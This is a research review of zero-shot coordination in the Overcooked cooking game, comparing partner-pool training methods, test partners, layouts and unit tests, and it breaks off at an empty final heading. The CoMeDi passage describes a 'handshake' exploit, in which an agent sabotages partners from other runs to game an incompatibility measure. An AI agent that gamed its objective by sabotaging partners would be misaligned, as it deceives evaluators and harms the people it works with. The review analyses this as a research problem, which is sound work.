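# Harder tests of the claim that diverse training partners make AI agents better teammates

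## The game, the training methods and the claim under test

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building an AI agent that can work, without further training, with a partner it has not trained with. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, framed it as a problem for several designers who each train an agent for the same cooperative task. The designers may agree beforehand on a training method but not on a strategy, and their agents then have to play together once. Later work mostly uses the term more loosely, for any partner who was absent from training, and the partner that matters most is usually a person.

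Much of this research uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use it, almost all of them about covering the space of possible partners. The dominant idea is to train the agent with a pool of simulated partners (a partner pool) that is as varied as possible, so that any new partner will resemble one it has trained with. Most of the evidence that this works comes from five small kitchen layouts in the game.

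### The game

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the research version of the game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small grid and can see all of it. At every timestep each cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact" with the tile it faces, for example to take an onion from a dispenser, drop it in a pot or set it on a counter. Three onions fill a pot, and the soup cooks for 20 timesteps. When one of the cooks puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving tile, both receive a reward of 20. Carroll and colleagues ran episodes of 400 timesteps. A score of 200 means the pair delivered ten soups. Because the reward is shared, a cook loses no reward by stepping aside for a partner who is better placed.

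Their five kitchens have become the standard layouts:

- Cramped Room is a tiny shared space where the cooks easily collide, so the difficulty is mostly one of movement.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts one cook closer to the onions and the other closer to the serving tile. A good pair divides the work accordingly.
- Coordination Ring is a loop. Both cooks have to travel between its bottom-left and top-right corners without blocking each other.
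- Forced Coordination removes collisions altogether, but neither cook can serve a soup alone, so the two need a joint plan for handing things over.
- Counter Circuit is a loop around a counter. The good strategy, which is not obvious, is to pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it.

Laboratories set up and score the game differently, so raw scores from different papers can seldom be compared directly. For example, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) uses tomatoes instead of onions, measures deliveries instead of reward, and has episodes of a different length.

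### Why self-play fails with strangers

The simplest way to train a cook is self-play, in which the agent plays with a copy of itself and a learning algorithm reinforces whatever raised the shared score. Suppose that two cooks trained this way on Coordination Ring both end up circling clockwise. They never meet head-on, so they score well. Another training run, started from a different random seed, produces two cooks who circle anticlockwise and score just as well. If one cook from each run is paired with the other, they meet in the corridor and get stuck, because neither has ever had to back up. If a smooth game scores 1 and a jam scores 0, and each run independently has an even chance of settling on either direction, every cook scores 1 with its own partner and an average of 0.5 with a cook from another run.

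Carroll and colleagues saw something close to this with people, though they call these observations speculative. On Coordination Ring, their self-play agents could usually handle movement in only one direction for any given part of the task. People had no such preference, and the agents kept bumping into them until the person gave way. A habit like "always clockwise" is a convention, which *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) defines as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem.

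More self-play does not fix this. In a zero-sum game such as chess, an opponent gains by finding your weaknesses, so training keeps producing new situations. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) that cooperative games lack this pressure, because once a pair has settled on a approach that works, neither player gains by changing it alone. A partner's surprises also do harm, since one cook's blunder in the kitchen hurts both cooks, whereas a chess player benefits from an opponent's blunder.

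*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the current definitions of the scores used to measure this problem. The self-play score measures how well an agent does with a copy of itself, and the cross-play score measures how well it does with agents from other runs of the same method. The difference between them is the self-play to cross-play gap. Held-out cross-play uses partners from other methods. In one of the paper's tasks, four agents start in the middle of a five-by-five grid and must end up on four different destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Plain self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other runs.

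Every pool method relies on the idea of a best response to a partner, which is the policy that scores highest with that partner. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as $BR(\pi) = \arg\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \pi)$, where $J$ is the expected score of the pair. The best response to a clockwise cook is to circle clockwise. The best response to a pool that contains both kinds of cook is to watch which way the partner sets off and then circle the same way. We would want an agent to do this with a stranger too, which is the reason for training against a pool.

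### How each method gets its variety

Fictitious co-play, the method of Strouse and colleagues, is the template. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in random seed and kept three snapshots of each: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained. Then they froze all 96 snapshots and trained one new agent as the best response to them. The procedure does nothing else to make the agents differ, so the conventions they learn depend on chance.

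Most of the later pool methods began as objections to some part of that recipe. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) and *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Lupu, Hu and Foerster, 2021) added an explicit diversity objective rather than relying on chance. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) objected that every member of such a pool still pursues the official score, while a real person might have other preferences, such as a dislike of onions. In *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) objected that an agent can raise its mean score over a pool and still work very badly with some of its members. In *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*,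 Yan, Guo and colleagues objected to the amount of computation a pool requires.

| Method | Partner pool? | Where the variety comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play (FCP), Strouse and colleagues | Yes | Random seeds supply different conventions, and saved snapshots supply different levels of skill. |
| Maximum-entropy population (MEP), Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Each member earns a bonus for actions that the pool as a whole seldom takes in that situation. |
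| TrajeDi, Lupu and colleagues | Yes | A term in the training loss pushes apart the members' probabilities of producing each whole course of play. The common best response trains at the same time. |
| CoMeDi, Sarkar and colleagues | Yes | Each new member trains to score well with itself and badly with whichever earlier member suits it best. |
| COLE, Li and colleagues | Yes, and it grows during training | Each new agent trains with itself and with a mixture of earlier agents, weighted towards those that coordinate badly with the rest. |
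| Hidden-utility self-play (HSP), Yu and colleagues | Yes | Some members train on randomly drawn rewards for game events, which their partner cannot see. A filter drops near-duplicates. |
| E3T, Yan and colleagues | No | The partner is a blend of the agent's own current policy and a random one. |
| Other-play, Hu and colleagues | No | The partner is a copy of the agent that sees the game relabelled under a known symmetry, such as left and right swapped. |
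| Cross-environment cooperation (CEC), Jha and colleagues | No | The agent plays with itself in a vast number of generated kitchens. The kitchens vary and the partner does not. |

Other-play solves the problem in a different way, which Hu and colleagues illustrate with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two strangers trained this way match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Other-play shuffles the nine identical levers between the two players during training, so no convention about them can form, and the agent learns to pull the tenth for a reliable 0.9. This requires knowing the game's symmetries in advance. A kitchen with its pots and dispensers in irregular places may not have any, and Li and colleagues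 note that other-play then reduces to self-play. Even where symmetries exist, *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) proves that several solutions can score equally well under other-play but not work together.

### The diversity claim in two steps

The claim behind the pool methods has two steps. The first is that the diversity objective makes the pool more varied, and the second is that an agent trained with the more varied pool does better with unfamiliar partners. A test can address either step.

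Zhao and colleagues tested step one for their own method. They measured population entropy (the entropy of the pool's average policy $\bar\pi$) at different weights on the diversity bonus. On Counter Circuit, it rose from 0.99 with no bonus to 1.79 at the largest weight. On Coordination Ring, it rose only from 0.88 to 1.00, and on several layouts a small bonus produced lower entropy than no bonus. So the objective works roughly as intended, at least at the larger weights.

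Whether that amounts to variety in the useful sense is less clear. The entropy of an average policy splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathcal{H}(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathcal{H}(\pi_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \bar\pi)$$

The left-hand sum measures how random each member is, and the right-hand sum measures how much the members differ from one another. A pool of identical cooks who all move at random would get the highest possible bonus. The task reward discourages this, since random cooks serve no soup, but the bonus itself rewards an increase in either sum. Sarkar and colleagues raise a further objection, which applies to the right-hand sum too. Two pairs of cooks may divide the work in exactly the same way but walk by different routes. Swapping a cook between the pairs would not change the score, but any measure built on action probabilities would still count the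 pairs as different.

CoMeDi's remedy is to measure variety by incompatibility, so a convention counts as new only if it scores badly with the existing ones. An agent can exploit this measure with what is called a handshake. For example, a cook puts a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. A partner from its own run picks the plate up, and the two cooperate as usual. If the plate stays where it is, the cook treats its partner as a stranger and sabotages the game. Its score with partners from other runs (cross-play) is then very low, even though its strategy is otherwise unchanged. CoMeDi counters this by starting some training games from positions reached through a random mix of own-team and cross-team play, then rewarding ordinary cooperation, so the cook can no longer use the handshake to decide whether to cooperate. "More varied" always means more varied by some measure, and a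 pool of partners can score high on one measure and low on another.

Step two rests on Zhao and colleagues' argument that a more diverse pool is likely to include more of human behaviour. In their formal version, if some member of the pool is close enough to the person's policy, the agent's score with that member sets a lower bound on its score with the person. This result depends on the pool containing such a member, and adding variety does not by itself bring the pool closer to how people play. For example, a pool with a hundred different ways of cooking onion soup may not include any partner that uses tomatoes.

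The clearest early support for the claim comes from a game much simpler than the kitchen game. Lupu, Hu and Foerster used a ten-by-ten table of payoffs in which one player picks a row and the other a column. There are many ways to earn the full reward of 1, most of them incompatible with each other, and one column gives the full reward with two different rows. They trained 50 two-member pools with the TrajeDi term and 50 without it, each with a common best response. With the term, best responses from separate runs scored as well with each other as with themselves. Without it, they scored only slightly better than chance with each other. But in a game that lasts a single move, a different action is a different strategy, so the objection about walking routes cannot arise. In the full conference paper of the same title, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) also tested the term in the card game Hanabi,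 where it again improved cross-play.

Comparisons between complete methods are harder to interpret because the methods differ in more than their diversity objective. MEP also makes the final agent practise more often with the partners it finds hardest, so MEP could beat FCP entirely because of this practice schedule, rather than its pool. A win for E3T or CEC, which have no pool, would show that a varied pool is unnecessary, but not that variety in a pool is useless.

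### Test partners, and what counts as a difference

Human partners matter most, but tests with them are expensive and can't be repeated exactly. People also adapt to the agent. Carroll and colleagues noticed that players learned their agent's habits during an episode and worked around them, which makes a rigid agent seem like a better teammate than it is.

Testing with a human proxy, a model trained to imitate recorded human play, is cheaper than testing with people and can be repeated. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people per layout and split them into two groups. They trained the proxy on one group and a separate imitation model, used as a training partner, on the other. The proxies sometimes got stuck walking into the other cook, until the researchers added a rule that forces a random move after three timesteps in one place. The proxies also played poorly on Forced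 Coordination and Counter Circuit, the two layouts that most need a joint plan, and they do not adapt the way people do.

Other self-play agents take almost no effort to obtain as test partners, but they tend to resemble the training pool. One of Strouse and colleagues' test groups consisted of self-play agents that differed in seed, architecture and training time, much like FCP's own training partners. Cross-play has a related problem, because it pairs agents from different runs of the same method. If those runs all happen to settle on the same convention, the method will score very well, even if that convention suits other partners badly.

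Scripted partners follow hand-written rules, such as handling only tomatoes. They are independent of any training pool, and the tester knows exactly what they do. But someone has to write them, usually from scratch for each kitchen, and they cover only the behaviour their author thought of. Preference-biased partners, trained on a reward that also favours or penalises certain events, are a newer attempt to get the same independence without hand-written rules. With any of these partners, a raw score reflects the partner's competence as well as the agent's, so Wang and colleagues divide it by the score of the partner's approximate best response to get best-response proximity (BR-Prox).

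A test separates two methods when the difference between their scores is larger than the variation over training runs and partners. The four-destination task of Kang and colleagues shows both outcomes, at least for variation over training runs. Over ten runs each, FCP averaged 236 in cross-play, with a standard deviation of 20, while MEP averaged 128 and E3T 131, each with a standard deviation of 16. The task separates FCP from MEP, with FCP ahead even though it has no diversity objective. It does not separate MEP from E3T, because the three-point difference between them is smaller than the variation over runs.

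The same standard applies to rankings. A ranking has changed if one method clearly beats another in trials with people on the standard layouts but clearly loses to it on a harder test. A swap within the noise does not count. A test cannot change a ranking if every method scores close to zero, or close to the maximum, on it.

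## Controlled experiments on the standard layouts

The cooks who jam in Coordination Ring prefer opposite directions, but they have also never practised getting out of a jam. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) used the five standard layouts to test how much of the gap between self-play and cross-play comes from such unfamiliar states.

Their suspicion came from playing with the agents Carroll and colleagues had put online. In Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, a person could stall an agent just by leaving plates on several counters. The agent would stand in a corner, or keep picking up the same onion and putting it back. It could still do every step the next soup required, so a clash of conventions is a poor explanation.

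Gessler and colleagues list three possible causes of a gap. A training run may have settled on a poor strategy, a good strategy may fail in states the agent has not practised, or two conventions may be incompatible. They call only the last a "true coordination challenge".

### The Button Game

A toy game shows that unfamiliar states can produce a gap on their own. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of $N$ buttons. Button $a$ lights bulb $2a$ for a cat and bulb $2a+1$ for a dog. Bob sees the bulb and guesses which animal it was. Both players get 10 points for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Bob doesn't need to know which button Alice favours, because an even bulb always means a cat and an odd bulb a dog.

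Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs separately. Each pair did well together, but the players failed with partners from other pairs. Suppose one Alice settles on button 3. Her Bob only sees bulbs 6 and 7, so he learns the right guess for those two and nothing about the rest. If he meets an Alice who prefers button 5, bulb 10 or 11 lights up, and his guess is arbitrary. The researchers also trained a Bob as the best response to an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob saw every bulb in training and scored perfectly with every Alice.

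This failure and a clash of conventions look the same in the scores, so a score gap alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The remedy was a more varied partner, which also bears on the diversity claim. Varied partners can help simply by leading the agent into more states, and in this game a partner that acted at random was varied enough.

### Restarting from states that strangers cause

The kitchen experiment gives agents the unfamiliar states without the unfamiliar partners. For each layout, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in ordinary self-play, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained another ten for the same number of timesteps with a change to how episodes begin:

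1. The ten agents play several episodes in every pairing, and the researchers save every tenth state.
2. Each agent then trains with a copy of itself as usual, except that every episode starts from a randomly chosen saved state.
3. The researchers repeat both steps with the updated agents, for ten rounds in all.

An agent in this group may begin an episode in the middle of a jam between two agents that had not trained together. But its partner is always a copy of itself, so it never trains with an agent from another run. Gessler and colleagues argue that this prevents the ten agents from forming a shared convention.

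They then scored all the pairings within each group over 500 episodes. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Self-play with restarts | Cross-play with restarts | Gap with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 ± 1 | 257 ± 2 | 2 | 259 | 255 ± 6 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 ± 1 | 278 ± 1 | 0 | 277 ± 1 | 276 ± 1 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 ± 8 | 96 ± 72 | 118 | 269 ± 44 | 198 ± 50 | 71 |
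| Forced Coordination | 199 ± 1 | 138 ± 70 | 61 | 200 ± 2 | 193 ± 21 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 ± 14 | 59 ± 57 | 104 | 184 ± 15 | 140 ± 38 | 44 |

Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages had almost no gap to begin with. Gessler and colleagues think this is because few strategies score highly there, so a stranger seldom does anything surprising. In the other three kitchens, some pairs of strangers trained by ordinary self-play did as well as practised pairs, while others delivered almost nothing, a spread the averages don't show. With restarts, no pairing failed completely.

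### How much of the gap came from unfamiliar states

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states cause most of the gap, and that the original Overcooked is therefore unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. Restarts removed about 87% of the gap in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. These figures support the first conclusion in two of the three kitchens that had a gap, but not in Coordination Ring.

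The size of the gap understates how much the restarts helped, though, because they also raised the self-play scores. In Coordination Ring, the cross-play score rose from 96 to 198, while the self-play score rose from 214 to 269. The cross-play gain closed 86% of the original gap to the old self-play score of 214. The same calculation gives 78% for Counter Circuit. After the restarts, agents that had not trained together scored nearly as well as training partners had before, but agents still scored much lower with a new partner than with their usual one.

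Part of the remaining loss in Coordination Ring may come from differences in skill rather than conventions. When paired with copies of themselves, about half of the restarted agents scored roughly the same as ordinary agents, while some found faster strategies worth around 300. Suppose that five agents scored 220 and five scored 318, which gives the reported average of 269, and that a mixed pair worked only as fast as its slower member. The average cross-play score would then be 242, even if no two agents got in each other's way. On these assumptions, differences in skill would account for 27 of the 71 points lost.

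A real convention probably accounts for some of the rest. Zhang and colleagues examined self-play agents that had trained across many generated kitchens and found that they still didn't agree on which way to circle Coordination Ring. In the bottom-left corner, holding an onion and facing up, some preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise lap, and others preferred to go right, which starts an anticlockwise one. This suggests that restarts teach cooks to get out of a jam, which prevents total failure, but that two cooks who prefer opposite directions still lose time. The agents in the restart experiment also had no memory, so they couldn't recall which way their partner went on the previous lap. Agents with memory might have closed more of the gap.

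The design also has some weaknesses. The saved states came from the same ten agents that later played together in the test, so each agent had practised recovering from trouble its future partners had caused. An eleventh agent, kept out of the process, would have better tested how the agents play with a stranger. The experiment also lacked a group that restarted from random positions, so we can't tell whether the states had to come from strangers or whether any varied set of starting points would have worked.

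No people took part, either, and Gessler and colleagues' result is about agents that all learned in the same way. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that a high score between runs of the same method is necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers. Gessler and colleagues accept that partners who vary more in skill and strategy pose a harder problem, and that the original Overcooked could be a challenging test for that.

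It also doesn't show that varied partner pools are useless. The experiment on the standard layouts included no pool method, and a pool may be a perfectly good way to expose an agent to unfamiliar states, which people certainly cause. But it does suggest a tougher baseline. The restarted agents had no partner pool and no diversity objective, and they still improved greatly with strangers. If a diversity method beats only ordinary self-play on these layouts, the improvement could come entirely from seeing more states. (On the new tasks with hidden information that Gessler and colleagues built, the same restarts do not close the gap.)

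### Which layouts separate the methods

Wang and colleagues compared six methods (FCP, MEP, TrajeDi, HSP, COLE and E3T) with plain self-play on four of the standard layouts, leaving out Cramped Room. They tested each method with partner agents trained to have hidden preferences and scored it by best-response proximity. The methods scored similarly on Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, and plain self-play did well on both.

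They attribute this to how little the cooks share in these kitchens. In both layouts the cooks work in separate areas and cannot block each other, and in Asymmetric Advantages each can make and deliver a soup alone. Self-play can therefore easily teach an agent most of what it needs to work with a stranger. The methods' results differed more in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where both cooks use the same narrow loop. Restarts also left the largest gaps in these two kitchens.

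The results for Forced Coordination are harder to reconcile. For ordinary self-play, Gessler and colleagues found a gap of 61, while Kang and colleagues found one of 190, with strangers scoring only 10 together. Kang and colleagues also found a gap of 66 in Cramped Room, where Gessler and colleagues found 2. Only Asymmetric Advantages had almost no gap for ordinary self-play in both experiments. Both teams used versions of the game from the same software library, but they trained their agents differently. For example, Gessler and colleagues gave a larger bonus for keeping actions random during training (a weight of 0.04 against 0.01). That would lead agents into more states and might shrink the gap, although neither team tested this explanation.

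Kang and colleagues' cross-play scores for self-play and four of the other methods show how much the layouts differ. The spreads are standard deviations over ten training runs, and the last two rows are simple averages of the scores above them.

| Layout | Self-play | FCP | MEP | E3T | CEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 187 ± 36 | 227 ± 19 | 205 ± 7 | 165 ± 27 | 219 ± 19 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 499 ± 9 | 479 ± 25 | 64 ± 50 | 226 ± 4 | 251 ± 17 |
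| Coordination Ring | 41 ± 11 | 166 ± 11 | 143 ± 11 | 98 ± 24 | 175 ± 16 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 ± 11 | 140 ± 9 | 43 ± 10 | 105 ± 22 | 81 ± 13 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 ± 12 | 107 ± 17 | 83 ± 11 | 38 ± 9 | 52 ± 12 |
| Average of all five | 154 | 224 | 108 | 126 | 156 |
| Average without Asymmetric Advantages | 68 | 160 | 119 | 102 | 132 |

Forced Coordination clearly separates several methods here, but it did not in Wang and colleagues' test. The two tests used different partners and different scores, so whether a layout separates methods seems to depend on the partners as well as the kitchen.

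Asymmetric Advantages has the widest spread of any layout, from 64 to 499. However, the methods that scored badly with strangers also scored badly with copies of themselves. In those pairings, MEP scored 40 and E3T scored 229, while plain self-play scored 500. The spread mostly reflects how well each method learned to cook in that kitchen, and shows very little about how it copes with a change of partner.

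FCP's lead over MEP in this table can't show whether MEP's diversity objective helped, because the pool sizes also differed. Kang and colleagues gave FCP a pool of 30 partners and MEP a population of four.

### What an average over the five layouts can hide

Papers often summarise a method by its average over the standard layouts. Zhang and colleagues do this in their main cross-play comparison, where their own method, a partner pool trained across generated kitchens, performs best.

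Such an average can mislead badly. In Kang and colleagues' scores, the diversity method MEP has a higher mean than plain self-play on every layout except Asymmetric Advantages, and over those four layouts it averages 119 to self-play's 68. Averaging over all five layouts reverses the order, with 154 for self-play and 108 for MEP, which makes self-play look much better with strangers. An average could just as easily create a false advantage for a diversity method, if that method happened to learn Asymmetric Advantages well and its rivals did not.

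Dividing each score by a reference score for its layout would stop one high-scoring layout from dominating the average, but layouts where the methods perform equally well would still shrink the average difference between them. If two of the five layouts show no difference, a 10-point advantage on each of the other three becomes a 6-point advantage in the average, which still includes noise from all five.

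A high average across the five layouts is therefore weak evidence that a diversity objective makes an agent better with partners it hasn't trained with. The scores for Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit are more informative if the paper reports them separately, alongside self-play scores. Even on those two layouts, the method's advantage could come from familiarity with more states alone, unless it also beats self-play with varied restarts.

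## Hand-written partners and unit tests

Every soup in the standard layouts is an onion soup, so partners can differ only in how they make it. Yu and colleagues built two layouts with tomatoes, where partners can also differ in what they cook.

In Distant Tomato, the cooks can make soup from three onions or from three tomatoes, and either soup earns 20. Tomato soup cooks in 10 timesteps instead of 20, but the tomatoes are so far away that making onion soup still earns more overall. A soup that mixes the two earns nothing. Many Orders has three pots, and the cooks can serve onion soup, tomato soup, or a soup of one onion and two tomatoes.

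When Yu and colleagues ran FCP on Distant Tomato, every member of the pool learned to cook only onion soup, and so did the agent trained with that pool. If a partner had already put tomatoes in a pot, the agent added onions and ruined the soup.

More variety of the same kind would not have helped. Partners who maximise the official score may take different routes to the onions or divide the work differently, but switching to tomatoes would lower their score, so training discourages it. MEP and TrajDiv give up some score for variety. To earn MEP's bonus for unusual actions, though, a cook would probably lose less score by wandering a little on the way to the onions than by switching to a slower recipe. In Yu and colleagues' tests, agents trained with these two pools did about as badly with a tomato cook as the FCP agent did.

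### A partner with a private reward

Yu and colleagues' remedy, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), starts from a game between two cooks. The agent maximises the task reward $R_t$, while its partner maximises a different reward, $R_w$, which the agent cannot see. A pair of policies is an equilibrium if neither cook can raise its own reward by changing only its own policy.

They prove that for any fixed partner policy there is some private reward that makes it one side of an equilibrium. The proof works backwards from the policy to the reward:

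1. Fix the partner's policy and let the agent play the best response to it under the task reward. The agent then has nothing to gain by changing.
2. Treat the agent as part of the kitchen, which leaves the partner with an ordinary single-player problem.
3. Suppose that the partner also earns a bonus for acting randomly, with weight $\alpha$. Its best policy then picks each action with probability $\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the action's long-run value. The partner's action probabilities therefore fix how much better one action must be than another, and a suitable choice of reward produces exactly those differences.

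Without the bonus for randomness, the result would be trivial, because a private reward of zero everywhere would make any policy an equilibrium. A partner that gets zero reward whatever it does can't do better by changing its policy.

The lemma covers only partners who don't adapt. A policy here depends only on the current state of the kitchen, so it can't describe a person who starts on tomatoes but switches to onions after seeing the agent keep bringing them. The lemma also shows only that a suitable reward exists, not that a random search will find rewards that resemble people's preferences.

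To make the search manageable, HSP uses only private rewards that are linear in game events:

$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s, a_1, a_2)$$

Here $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$ has just happened, and $w_k$ is the reward the partner gets for it. A partner that gets 10 for putting a tomato in a pot, −10 for putting an onion in, and 0 for everything else prefers to cook with tomatoes. The lemma allows any reward, so it doesn't guarantee that this narrower family covers every fixed partner. For instance, no event records which way a cook walks, so these rewards can't directly express a preference for circling clockwise.

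Yu and colleagues trained 36 partners with randomly drawn weights and kept 18 that differed widely in how often each event occurred. They filled the other 18 places in the pool with ordinary MEP members. They also chose the values from which the weights were drawn. In both tomato kitchens, fetching a tomato could be worth 0, 10 or 20, while fetching an onion could be worth −5, 0 or 5. The pool was therefore biased towards tomatoes.

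### Scores with scripted partners

The test partners follow simple rules. One script keeps putting onions in the pots, and another does the same with tomatoes. Two more split their time between filling pots with one ingredient and delivering soup. Others scatter onions or dishes over the counters, which mostly gets in the way. A script with nothing to do walks to a random empty square.

Yu and colleagues trained five agents per method and tested them on three standard layouts and the two tomato kitchens. The table also includes their results with human proxies, which exist only for the onion kitchens. The spreads are standard deviations over training runs, and all figures are averages over the agent's two starting positions.

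| Layout | Partner | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Human proxy | 243 ± 9 | 248 ± 3 | 242 ± 5 | 259 ± 3 |
| | Pots onions | 335 ± 13 | 331 ± 14 | 324 ± 17 | 377 ± 10 |
| | Pots onions and delivers | 298 ± 3 | 299 ± 3 | 290 ± 5 | 300 ± 4 |
| Coordination Ring | Human proxy | 161 ± 2 | 163 ± 1 | 146 ± 3 | 160 ± 3 |
| | Scatters onions | 109 ± 8 | 124 ± 3 | 117 ± 9 | 121 ± 13 |
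| | Scatters dishes | 94 ± 4 | 100 ± 5 | 107 ± 5 | 115 ± 7 |
| Counter Circuit | Human proxy | 94 ± 2 | 110 ± 2 | 57 ± 9 | 107 ± 3 |
| | Scatters onions | 64 ± 9 | 89 ± 5 | 82 ± 13 | 108 ± 4 |
| | Scatters dishes | 57 ± 5 | 53 ± 2 | 57 ± 2 | 79 ± 4 |
| Distant Tomato | Pots tomatoes | 16 ± 5 | 20 ± 11 | 23 ± 10 | 278 ± 14 |
| | Pots tomatoes and delivers | 178 ± 6 | 180 ± 9 | 165 ± 20 | 235 ± 15 |
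| Many Orders | Pots tomatoes | 283 ± 16 | 226 ± 61 | 259 ± 8 | 318 ± 9 |
| | Pots tomatoes and delivers | 329 ± 5 | 328 ± 13 | 296 ± 2 | 325 ± 4 |

With human proxies, HSP led the next-best method by 11 points on Asymmetric Advantages and trailed MEP by 3 on the other two layouts. With scripted partners on the same layouts, its lead reached 42 points on Asymmetric Advantages and about 20 on Counter Circuit. HSP beat MEP by 37 points with an extra Counter Circuit script that leaves onions on the middle counter for the agent to collect.

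HSP's 255-point lead on Distant Tomato is far larger than its other leads, but it depends on the partner's script. When the tomato cook also spent half its time delivering, the other three methods' scores recovered to between 165 and 180, probably because a partner who is busy delivering interferes with fewer onion soups. On Many Orders, the same change eliminated HSP's lead.

Setting HSP aside, these results also provide an unusually clean test of diversity objectives. FCP, MEP and TrajDiv each had a pool of 36, with three snapshots from each of 12 partners. Yu and colleagues also dropped MEP's extra practice with difficult partners, so the objective was the main thing that differed. MEP clearly beat FCP when the partner scattered onions, by 15 points on Coordination Ring and 25 on Counter Circuit. With the script that leaves onions on the middle counter, MEP was 38 points ahead of FCP from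 one of the two starting positions. On average, it had no clear advantage with the remaining scripts. So an objective that varies how partners act helped with some strange partners, but it did not help with a partner following a different recipe.

Which method scores higher can also depend on whether the partner is a script or a human proxy. On Counter Circuit, FCP scored 37 points higher than TrajDiv with the human proxy but 18 points lower with the script that scatters onions. Both differences are larger than the spread over training runs.

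### Unit tests

A game score adds up everything that happens in an episode, so it can hide a failure in an uncommon situation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) adapts unit testing from software engineering, where programmers write small tests for the odd inputs most likely to break a program. Each test puts an agent in a situation where the right move is obvious to a person and checks whether the agent makes it within a time limit.

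They wrote three kinds of test:

- State tests have a right answer that is roughly the same for any partner. For example, a finished soup is sitting on a counter and the agent should deliver it, or the agent is holding something useless and should put it down.
- Partner tests depend on what the other cook is doing. If the agent is blocking a partner who insists on delivering a soup, it should get out of the way.
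- Memory tests use a partner who stands still or acts at random. The agent should notice this from the partner's past behaviour and take over its work.

Each situation came in several versions, because moving an irrelevant dish can change what a trained agent does. The score was the share of 50 attempts that succeeded. For comparison, Knott and colleagues measured each agent's average reward with 20 simulated people it had not trained with. Half were models trained to imitate recorded human play, and half were hand-designed planners with human-like faults, such as pausing to think or failing to look far ahead.

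They compared three changes to training on four new kitchens, with five training runs each. The first started episodes from states in recorded games between people. The second replaced the imitation model that served as the training partner with a planner. The third used a population of 20 training partners instead of one.

Starting episodes from varied states improved scores on nearly all the tests. The average reward stayed the same for agents trained with imitation models and fell for those trained with planners, so anyone looking only at reward would have rejected the change. The improved scores fit the restart experiment of Gessler and colleagues, in which practice in unfamiliar states helped agents work with strangers. Replacing a single imitation model with a single planner also left the average reward almost unchanged, but it improved scores on the state tests when episodes started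 normally.

The reward could also mislead in the other direction. Agents trained with ten imitation models and ten planners earned much more reward than agents trained with 20 imitation models, but their test scores were about the same. The simulated people used to measure reward were also half imitation models and half planners, which probably favoured the agents trained with the mixture. All of the improvement in reward came from one of the four kitchens.

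The population results complicate the diversity claim. Training with twenty imitation models that differed only in random seed led to better unit test scores and higher reward than training with one. Training with twenty planners, hand-picked to be as different as possible, typically made no difference or made the results worse. Planners with randomly chosen settings worked better than the hand-picked ones overall, though not in every kitchen.

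Knott and colleagues suspect that the planners were too varied for the agent to learn to play with them all. Yu and colleagues' experiments give some support for this. Their training against the HSP pool became unstable, and in three kitchens broke down, unless each update used a large batch of games. If this explanation is right, a varied pool may need much more training before it helps, and a comparison with a fixed training budget may understate its value.

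None of the trained agents scored above 65% on the tests. The tests were passable, since a planner set to maximum ability scored 86% on the state tests and 95% on the partner tests. It also scored 75% on the memory tests, despite having almost no memory. An agent can evidently pass many of the memory tests by doing the most urgent job, so a good score on them is weak evidence that it recognises what kind of partner it has. The imitation models passed only 21% of the state tests, which is another reason to distrust them as substitutes for people in unfamiliar game situations.

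### Scripted partners in 2026

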